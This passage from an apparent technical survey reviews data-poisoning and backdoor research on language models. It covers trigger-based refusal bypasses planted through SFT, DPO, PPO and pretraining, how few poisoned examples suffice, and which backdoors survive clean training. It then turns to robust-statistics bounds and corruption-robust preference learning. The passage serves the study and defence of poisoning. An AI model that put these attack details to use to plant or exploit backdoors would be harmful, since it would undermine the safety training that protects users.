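When the model had already been trained on 22 poisoned demonstrations, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs had the same effect as poisoning 2% without them. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. That description fits the SFT attack well, but the DPO attack succeeded 92.8% of the time by itself. It is unclear which model these figures describe. The caption names Qwen3 1.7B and also covers a successful PPO attack, but Sanderson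 and colleagues describe that model in the text as entirely resistant to the PPO attack.

With PPO, corrupting 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself, and the SFT backdoor did not survive training with a clean reward model. Together, the two attacks restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in Qwen3 1.7B, even when 10% of the pairs were corrupt. This fits the earlier explanation of why PPO is hard to poison, since the bad SFT demonstrations supply harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. DPO pairs already contain harmful answers, so a DPO attack can work without poisoned SFT data.

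Rando and Tramèr did obtain a backdoor with PPO by corrupting 5% of the comparisons. Their models were older and were trained differently before PPO, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Suppressed or erased?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on a comparison between models with clean and poisoned SFT. Poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs did not fully succeed after clean SFT, but it did after poisoned SFT, even though the other 99% of the pairs were clean. Some effect of the poisoned SFT must therefore have lasted into DPO and helped the attack.

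Such a remnant could exist even when the measured success rate is zero, because DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of giving an answer, so earlier differences carry over. Suppose a backdoored model complies with triggered requests at odds of 10 to 1 and an unpoisoned model at odds of 1 to 1,000. If clean DPO divides both odds by 1,000, the backdoored model complies about 1% of the time and the unpoisoned model about once in a million requests. A test with 250 prompts, as in this study, could miss the difference. But if poisoned pairs weakened the push towards refusal, so that DPO divided the odds by only 10, the backdoored model would comply half the time and the unpoisoned model about once in 10,000 requests.

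However, the models in the two-stage experiments went straight from poisoned SFT to poisoned DPO or PPO, so these experiments did not test whether a backdoor can return after being removed. The bad demonstrations may just have made the second attack easier. The three-stage run is a more direct test. It used poisoned SFT, clean DPO and then PPO with 5% of the reward model's pairs corrupted, and the backdoor did not return. Clean DPO had either erased it or suppressed it too deeply for this attack to revive. A backdoor planted during DPO did persist through PPO, but the reward model in that run was also poisoned.

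The attacks also needed to share a trigger. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the refusal demonstrations with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs with another, a clean reward model gave Llama's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The SFT backdoor gained little from the DPO poisoning. One attacker with access to both datasets could produce the combined effect, but two unconnected attackers probably would not.

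### Poison from pretraining

Pretraining data come largely from the open web, where an attacker can plant text without access to the developer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

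Three of the four planted behaviours persisted after later training. When triggered, models produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers, and this behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters repeated their private instructions more often than clean models did under a conventional attack. A third attack needed no trigger and made models favour particular products or false facts.

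The fourth behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the answers, often making them incoherent, but did not make them consistently less safe than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data for that design, may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. Another possible reason is that safety training directly taught the opposite behaviour but did not address gibberish.

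By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. They had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so the initial amount of poison was very different.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poison persisted strongly in agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands. The poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, and it trained the models to run an attacker's command. The researchers then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

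These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, so a rate of 92.7% could reflect an average success rate of 8% per attempt. The rate fell to 10.5% with a different trigger and to 3.2% with a different form of poisoned document. The DPO data concerned harmful conversations, so it provided little training signal against responding to a command-line trigger.

Evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that final success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference for one named entity over another. After clean SFT, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The behaviours and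 model sizes differ too much to predict from either result what would happen in a leading commercial model.

### A reasoning model after DPO

Unrelated preference training may leave a planted behaviour mostly intact. In *Thought-Transfer* (January 2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues tried to plant a product recommendation by poisoning ten (1%) of the 1,000 worked examples used to teach models to reason. They then trained a poisoned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using DPO on 10,000 preference examples about mathematics.

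Attack success fell from 60% to 56% after one pass and 51% after two. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 63.8% to 51.2% over the same passes, so the drop in attack success may reflect general damage to the model more than correction of the planted behaviour. In a larger model, further fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples lowered attack success only from 81% to 80%. These results do not show that lost refusals would persist equally well, because neither the recommendation data nor the mathematics data concerned safety.

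### Two hundred and fifty documents

If an attacker always had to poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, poisoning would become harder as datasets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

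The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

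The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text (higher perplexity means less predictable text). They considered an increase of 50 a clear sign of degraded text, and models of every size ended training with an increase above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had seen over 20 times as much clean data.

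They tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, as the poisoned share of the data varied between 0.1% and 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into one training batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

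Neither behaviour involves a backdoor bypassing refusal, because a freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues tested harmful compliance separately, during fine-tuning.

### From 1,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning examples

In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger was present. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it.

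The researchers summarised the Llama results with a fitted curve,

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count rises by only three or four. For a fixed success rate, the required count grows roughly as $\log\log n$, which is so slow that it is almost constant over this range.

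These curves are only rough descriptions. In a similar experiment, where the planted behaviour was GPT-3.5 Turbo switching to German, the fitted formula gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples for the same range of dataset sizes, but the actual runs reached that level somewhere between 50 and 90. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or the allowed mathematical operations can produce a different formula.

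The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate (the size of each update) sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number changes little as clean data are added, provided the behaviour and training method stay the same.

In the Llama experiment, each dataset contained as many refusals of untriggered harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the rest were harmless instructions. Growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore added no refusals. The experiment shows that irrelevant clean data barely dilute a backdoor, but it does not test the effect of a hundredfold increase in refusals.

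### Limits and an exception

Hu and colleagues' results with agents show that 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold. With their less effective trigger, agents trained on a pretraining corpus containing 2,500 poisoned documents produced the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 20.0% with about 500,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between the first two is probably noise. All were measured after clean post-training. The study shows that a harder behaviour can need far more poison, but it used only one corpus size, so it doesn't show whether the number needed grows with the amount of clean data.

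Further training also weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. As few as 100 of these counterexamples reduced attack success to below 30%. In Pythia, similar training with 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor therefore does not determine how well it survives.

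*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported a stranger exception, in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number sequences generated by a version of the model instructed to answer in German. The sequences contained no German, and every prompt included a trigger. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number sequences without the trigger to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of conversational prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

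They propose that the clean examples help the model work out what the trigger means. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, and training favours associating the behaviour with the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model. The behaviour then does not appear in conversations that have nothing to do with the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with the trigger instead. A simple regression model gives the strength of the learned behaviour as

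$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values in the paper ($a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples give $L=0.03$ alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, the same clean data bring $L$ to just 0.25. Clean data can raise the effect, but the number of poisoned examples sets its ceiling.

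The model began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones. Replacing the clean number sequences with general instructions removed the effect. In a related test of misaligned behaviour, the training examples gamed a task's scoring criteria and all carried the same special instruction. After training, 6.7% of answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before. The figure was 15.7% when only 20% of a dataset of the same size was poisoned and the rest was ordinary answers to similar tasks. This effect is smaller, but it means that testing suspicious data on their own can underestimate the damage they do in a mixture.

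### Reconciling the theorem with the experiments

The near-constant count seems to contradict Nika and colleagues' bound, which grows in proportion to the clean data. That growth comes from a worst-case assumption in the proof. Before they make it, Nika and colleagues express the number of identical pairs that an attacker can add to reach target weights $\omega^\dagger$ as

$$\left\lceil \frac{|\omega^\dagger \cdot g^\dagger|}{0.28} \right\rceil$$

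where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at those weights and 0.28 is roughly the greatest pull that one added pair can exert. To turn this into a formula that depends on the size of the dataset, they assume that every clean pair opposes the target as strongly as possible. A pair that does not oppose the target adds nothing to the required number.

A backdoor can be close to that case. Suppose a reward model has a feature that is active only when the trigger is present, and no clean pair contains the trigger. The attacker wants to give this feature a weight of $s$ and leave the other weights as they were after clean training. The clean gradient is already zero for the other weights, and the clean pairs contribute no gradient for this feature's weight. Only the penalty on large weights, of strength $\lambda$, remains, so the number of added pairs becomes $\lceil \lambda s^2/0.28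 \rceil$. For $\lambda=1$ and $s=5$, that is 90 pairs, whether the clean dataset has 50,000 pairs or 50 million.

So the theorem and the experiments are compatible. To change a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, the poison must outweigh the clean data about those prompts, while a trigger can create a kind of prompt that the clean data barely cover. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs support this explanation, since added refusals protected the model much less when the poison had a trigger. It can also explain some attacks without a trigger, such as Hillel and colleagues' false headlines, because the ordinary ratings in that experiment were about other subjects.

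But real models do not keep triggered prompts fully separate. Clean DPO suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor even though the clean pairs never contained the trigger, and counterexamples without a trigger weakened the switch to German. Refusal learned on ordinary prompts can evidently spread to triggered ones, especially when the clean training comes after the poison. In Clarke and colleagues' work, clean data instead strengthened the trigger's effect by making its meaning clearer. The calculation above leaves out both effects because it treats the trigger as a separate feature and covers only the end point of training.

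Whether the share or the count of poisoned pairs matters more is largely untested for preference data. The DPO and PPO experiments described earlier varied the amount of poison while keeping the dataset about the same size, so share and count rose together. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold, for example, was also a threshold of about 2,100 pairs. The share may matter more in PPO than in DPO, because it determines how often the model encounters the trigger while generating its own answers. Separating the effects of share and count would require keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones, first on unrelated subjects and then on the harmful requests the attacker is targeting.

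## Worst-case bounds from robust statistics

The experiments so far measured what particular attacks did to particular models. Robust statistics is the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. It covers how much error any attacker could cause by corrupting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and which methods keep that error as small as possible. Most of its theorems concern much simpler objects than language models.

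### What the adversary may do

Every worst-case bound in robust statistics assumes a contamination model, which specifies exactly what an adversary may do to the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three such models.

- **Huber contamination**, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is the weakest. The adversary picks a distribution $Q$ of bad examples, and every example in the dataset is then an independent draw from the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $P$ is the clean distribution.
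- **Oblivious contamination** lets the adversary coordinate the bad examples with one another. The adversary must still fix them, and their positions, before seeing any clean data.
- **Strong contamination** lets the adversary read the whole clean dataset and then replace any $\varepsilon n$ of its $n$ examples.

Rando and Tramèr's random poisoning was close to Huber contamination, because a randomly chosen pair with a trigger and a flipped label is a draw from a fixed distribution. Pathmanathan and colleagues searched the dataset for its most influential pairs, as a strong adversary can.

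Papers use the names of these contamination models inconsistently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) calls its model "Huber", but its attacker inspects the dataset before modifying up to $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ pairs, which is strong contamination. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "Huber" in the same way. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) calls the same attacker strong. A guarantee against the strong adversary also covers the weaker ones, so a reader who takes "Huber" literally would underrate the results that use that name.

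An adversary gains little from seeing the data first when the task is to estimate a mean, but gains more when the task is to test whether the mean has moved at all. Canonne and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, a test needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as much data against a strong adversary, which sees the data, as against an oblivious one, which does not. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, this is a factor of 100. Keeping training data secret might therefore be a partial defence, but they also give evidence that this gap disappears for any test fast enough to run in practice.

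All three models assume that the clean examples are i.i.d., which grouped or dependent preference data are not.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

Suppose a developer wants to know what share $p$ of annotators would prefer a refusal to a compliant answer for one harmful request. The true share is either $p_1$ or a higher value $p_2$. Under Huber contamination, the share that the developer observes is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon q$, where $q$ is the share of the adversary's own labels that favour refusal. The adversary can choose a different $q$ in each case, and the two cases look identical if

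$$(1-\varepsilon)(p_2 - p_1) = \varepsilon\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

Since $q_1$ and $q_2$ lie between 0 and 1, the right side can take any value up to $\varepsilon$. The adversary can therefore hide the difference whenever

$$p_2 - p_1 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the limit is 5.3 percentage points. The developer observes 50% both when 47.4% of annotators prefer the refusal and all the adversary's labels favour it, and when 52.6% prefer it and all the adversary's labels oppose it. With a million more labels from the same source, the developer could estimate the 50% very precisely but still couldn't tell which answer most annotators prefer.

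The same argument works for whole distributions. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the limit in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. No method can separate two distributions whose distance is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. A strong adversary can hide a difference about twice as large by raising the observed share by $\varepsilon$ in one case and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ in the other. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, true shares of just over 45% and just under 55% would look alike.

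Beyond these limits, more data help again. In a sequel, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, analyse a simple test that finds the event on which two distributions differ most and checks which of them better predicts its observed frequency. If the distance $T$ between them exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the test's two error probabilities add up to at most

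$$4\,e^{-n(T-2\varepsilon)^2/2}$$

With $\varepsilon=5\%$ and shares 15 points apart, about 4,800 labels bring this sum below 1%. The test does not require knowing $\varepsilon$, which is useful because nobody can estimate $\varepsilon$ from the data when $Q$ could be anything. In the example above, a clean dataset would also give 50% if annotators were evenly divided.

A given share of bad labels matters more in a large dataset than in a small one. The sampling error of a single preference rate is at most about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.2 percentage points with 500 labels and 0.22 with 50,000. If one per cent of the labels are bad, their effect can be smaller than the sampling error in the small dataset, but it is the main source of error in the large one. The worst-case error depends on the share of bad labels rather than their number because every clean label bears on the same question,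 which was not true of the backdoors in the previous section.

### Estimating a mean

The best-developed theory concerns the mean of a set of numbers or vectors. Training involves many such means, since each gradient step averages the gradients of individual examples. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) surveys what is possible against a strong adversary.

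The ordinary average offers no protection when values are unbounded, because moving one example far enough moves the average any distance. The median does much better. For data from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1, its error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the usual sampling error and the second is the error caused by corruption. No estimator can improve on either by more than a constant factor. If the developer knows only that the variance is at most 1, the error caused by corruption rises to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

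The two-distribution argument explains the difference. Suppose every value in one distribution is 0, while in another 99% of values are 0 and 1% are 10. Both have a variance below 1. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can add values of 10 to the first and make it look exactly like the second, yet their means differ by 0.1, or $\sqrt{0.01}$. Gaussian data rule out such distant clusters, so the same adversary can make two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 indistinguishable only if their means are within about 0.025 of each other.

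Simple methods become much worse in high dimensions. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. With 4,096 features, that multiplies the error from corruption by 64. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, keeps the error at order $\varepsilon$ for Gaussian data but is NP-hard to compute.

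In 2016, two groups found efficient algorithms that largely avoid the problem. For Gaussian data, one of these algorithms estimates the mean with an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ in any number of dimensions. It finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is larger than a Gaussian would produce, it removes the points furthest out in that direction and repeats. Once no direction has excess variance, it averages the remaining points. This works because corrupted points that shift the mean substantially also increase the variance.

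Statisticians often summarise an estimator's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction at which its error can no longer be bounded. The breakdown point is $1/n$ for the average of $n$ unbounded numbers and one half for the median. But a high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. For example, the coordinate-by-coordinate median has a high breakdown point, yet its error in high dimensions is far from the best possible.

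The concept also fits preference data awkwardly, because a preference rate always lies between 0 and 1, so its error is bounded even when every label is corrupt. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* uses a version for bounded errors, the smallest fraction of corrupt data that can move an estimate by more than a chosen amount $\delta$. For a majority vote, the natural choice of $\delta$ is the amount that changes the winner. An attacker can then flip fewer labels when annotators already disagree. Tying a unanimous vote requires flipping half the labels, but tying a vote of 79 to 21 requires flipping only 29%. Votes on safety questions would split roughly 79 to 21 if each annotator errs 21% of the time, as the agreement rate in *Safe RLHF* suggests.

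### A robust method for preferences

Mandal and colleagues extend these ideas from estimating means to learning policies from comparisons. Their dataset has $N$ pairs of trajectories (sequences of up to $H$ actions), with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each action has $d$ known features, and both the reward and the probability of each next situation are linear in those features. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, $H=1$. They measure failure by the suboptimality gap, the difference in average true reward between a target policy and the learned one.

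The method begins with a robust estimate of the reward. Ordinary training would choose reward weights $\theta$ that make all the labels as likely as possible. Trimmed maximum likelihood may ignore the worst-fitting fraction $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; \max_{S:\,|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i\in S} \log P_\theta(o_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the difference in features between the two trajectories of pair $i$, $o_i$ is its label, and $S$ is the set of pairs that the method keeps. Since the attacker may have altered the trajectories as well as the labels, the algorithm first filters out pairs with anomalous features. Checking every possible $S$ would take far too long, so it then fits $\theta$, drops the pairs that the fit makes least likely, and repeats both steps until the improvement falls below $\varepsilon^2$. This procedure may miss the best solution, but the proof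 allows for that.

If the data leave some rewards poorly determined, the method does not rely on $\hat\theta$ alone. It forms a confidence set of all reward weights whose average log-likelihood comes within

$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt d + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

of that of $\hat\theta$, where $\delta$ is now the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows but the first does not, so the set never closes in on a single reward.

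Finally, the method searches for a pessimistic policy, one that does as well as possible under the least favourable reward in the set. This makes the policy less likely to choose an action that looks excellent only because of a few doubtful labels. The policy step uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that is also robust to corruption.

How fast the error shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations and actions on which the policy will be judged.

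- Under **uniform coverage**, the pairs vary substantially in every direction of the feature space. The robust estimate is then accurate enough to use directly, without a confidence set, and the error is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$.
- A **low relative condition number** requires the data to cover only the directions that matter for the target policy. The error is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.
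- Adding a **bounded generalized coverage ratio**, a different condition on how well the data cover the target policy's average features, reduces the error to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The intermediate rate may be an artifact of the method. It arises because the robust learning algorithm returns only a policy and its estimated value, so the method must try many random changes to the reward to find which way to adjust it. The number of calls to that algorithm grows as $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$, or $10^{11}$ for ten features, one step and 1% corruption. The version with the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate uses a new algorithm that also returns the direction of adjustment. Nika and colleagues extended the theory to several agents with separate preferences, again with a nearly linear rate under uniform coverage and a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate under a weaker condition.

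The "nearly proportional" rate is $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, and its second factor matters at realistic doses. The table gives the value of each rate, leaving out all other factors in the bounds.

| Coverage assumption | Rate | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nearly linear | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Low relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
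| The same, plus bounded coverage ratio | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

At 1% corruption, the nearly linear rate is barely better than the square-root rate, and at 5% it is worse. It is clearly better only at much lower levels of corruption.

The factors left out of the table are a bigger obstacle. The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound is proportional to $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$. For a single step ($H = 1$) with 4,096 features ($d = 4{,}096$) and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is about 26,000 before constants. Under the method's assumptions, rewards lie between $-64$ and 64, so no policy can fall short by more than 128. On this rough calculation, the bound is informative only when fewer than about one pair in four million is corrupt.

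The uniform-coverage theorem instead requires the coverage constant $\xi$ to be at least $5\varepsilon$. With one step, $\xi$ cannot exceed $4/d$, because feature differences of limited length cannot vary strongly in many directions at once. At 1% corruption, the theorem therefore applies only when there are at most 80 features.

Another constant, $\kappa$, grows as labels approach unanimity. It must be at least $1/(p(1-p))$ for every preference probability $p$ in the data. This expression equals 4 for an even split and about 101 at 99% agreement. The guarantee is therefore weakest where annotators agree most, and developers would hope for such agreement on plainly dangerous requests.

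Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in preliminary grid-world simulations, not on language models. The results show that robust learning from preferences is possible in principle, and they show how coverage affects it, but they don't give a usable error bound for a chatbot.

### What no method can avoid

Some dependence on the number of features is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues proved that in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, every algorithm can be forced into an error of order $Hd\varepsilon$. Their setting uses numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but the argument is simple and does not depend much on the type of feedback.

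If a dataset covers 50 separate cases, each with its own unknown reward, at least one case accounts for no more than 2% of the data, however the developer collects them. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the dataset can therefore corrupt half of that case's examples, which can change its apparent average reward by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true reward of some alternative lies halfway between the original and altered averages, the learner cannot tell which option is better. Whichever it chooses, it loses 0.25 in one of the two possible situations.

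In general, an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the whole dataset can corrupt a fraction $d\varepsilon$ of the examples of the rarest case. Once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the adversary can corrupt all of those examples. This does not happen when estimating a single mean, because every example contributes to the same estimate. The adversary only has to change rewards and needs no access to the clean data.

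Zhang and colleagues also showed that, without full coverage, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless the amount of corruption is known in advance. Suppose option A makes up 1% of a dataset and always received the maximum reward of 1, while option B makes up the rest and averaged 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. If an adversary corrupted 1% of the data, A's true reward could be 0. An algorithm that learns the best policy from every clean dataset has to choose A, which gives 0.5 less reward than B if A's true reward is 0, while an algorithm that always rejects A makes the wrong choice when the data are clean.

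This problem does not arise under uniform coverage, because no important option is that rare. Without uniform coverage, the developer has to supply $\varepsilon$ without being able to estimate it from the data. Mandal and colleagues' method needs this value for its trimming, and Trim-K, a defence for DPO from Yang and colleagues, needs an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.

### Complete failure on a rare slice

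All these guarantees for learned policies limit the average loss across situations. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.01. A model could satisfy it by losing 0.01 on every prompt, or by behaving perfectly on 99% of prompts and failing completely on the other 1%. If 0.2% of prompts concern one kind of harmful request, complete failure on all of them adds 0.002 to the average loss.

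The two-distribution argument shows how little corruption such a failure requires. Suppose a slice holds a share $q$ of the preference pairs, and its clean labels either all favour refusal or all favour compliance. The clean datasets in these two cases differ only in the slice, so the distance between their distributions is $q$. An adversary who flips half the slice's labels, or $q/2$ of all labels, makes the two cases indistinguishable. An adversary who can only add pairs must add as many as the slice already contains, which is $q/(1+q)$ of the enlarged dataset, or about $q$ when the slice is small.

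The table applies this to a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 pairs. The last column assumes that only 79% of the clean labels are right.

| Pairs in the slice | Share of dataset | Flips that leave a tie | Added pairs that leave a tie | Flips, if 79% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 2,500 (5%) | 5,000 | 1,450 (2.9%) |
| 100 | 0.2% | 50 (0.1%) | 100 | 29 (0.06%) |
| 10 | 0.02% | 5 (0.01%) | 10 | 3 (0.006%) |

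If a slice makes up 0.2% of the data, flipping 0.1% of all labels is enough to make the slice's labels favour neither answer, so they no longer determine which is correct. The model's behaviour then depends on the rest of its training. In the earlier DPO calculation, a tie left the model's refusal rate unchanged.

Trimming can make the result worse when the attacker has flipped most of the labels in a slice. If 60 of the 100 labels are flipped, trimmed maximum likelihood can fit the slice perfectly by dropping either the 60 flipped pairs or the 40 correct ones. Dropping the 40 uses less of the trimming allowance, so the method tends to discard the correct labels.

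Learning theorists have studied a version of this problem in which the attacker wants a classifier to fail on one chosen test example. In Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, the adversary sees the target and then replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data. If some rule in the class under consideration fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order

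$$d_{\text{VC}}\;\varepsilon$$

The VC dimension $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible combination. With $d_{\text{VC}}=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the error is of order 10%, a hundred times the corrupted fraction. This means that for about 10% of examples, an attacker who picked that example in advance could make the classifier get it wrong. A single poisoned dataset does not necessarily cause mistakes on all of them.

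When no rule fits the clean data perfectly, as with disputed preferences, the damage is greater. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the best achievable excess error in this case is of order $\sqrt{d_{\text{VC}}\,\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors, or about 32% for the same numbers. Only a learner that makes some of its choices at random can achieve this. An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule in the class.

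The lower bound from Chornomaz and colleagues uses the same idea as the slice argument. They imagine $d$ coins with unknown biases, each providing $1/d$ of the training data. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction for one coin corrupts only that coin's data, so a corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ of the whole training set becomes a fraction $d\varepsilon$ of that coin's data. Because a learner might still infer the target coin's bias from the other coins, they draw the biases independently at random, so that the other coins carry no information about the target.

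Refusals are not independent in this way, so what a model learns from related subjects could settle a tie in a poisoned slice. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures more generally that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. A learner that treats a slice of share $q$ as a separate subject must see about $1/q$ random examples to find one relevant example. The conjectured limit is then about $qN$ poisoned pairs, the size of the slice, which agrees with the table apart from a constant factor. A learner that generalises well from related subjects needs fewer examples and might tolerate more poisoned ones.

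A secret trigger is the extreme case because no clean pair contains it. This makes $q$ zero, so the worst-case argument gives no protection, whatever the size of the dataset. The few hundred poisoned examples that backdoors needed in experiments therefore reflect how these models learn, not a theoretical limit on the attacker.

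## Training methods built to resist corrupted preferences

A developer who suspects bad labels can change the training method as well as the data. Most published methods modify DPO, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. Some assume the errors are random, while one assumes only a limit on how many there are.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumed that every label flips independently with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\ell'$ the loss with its two answers swapped. Their method, rDPO, replaces $\ell$ with

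$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

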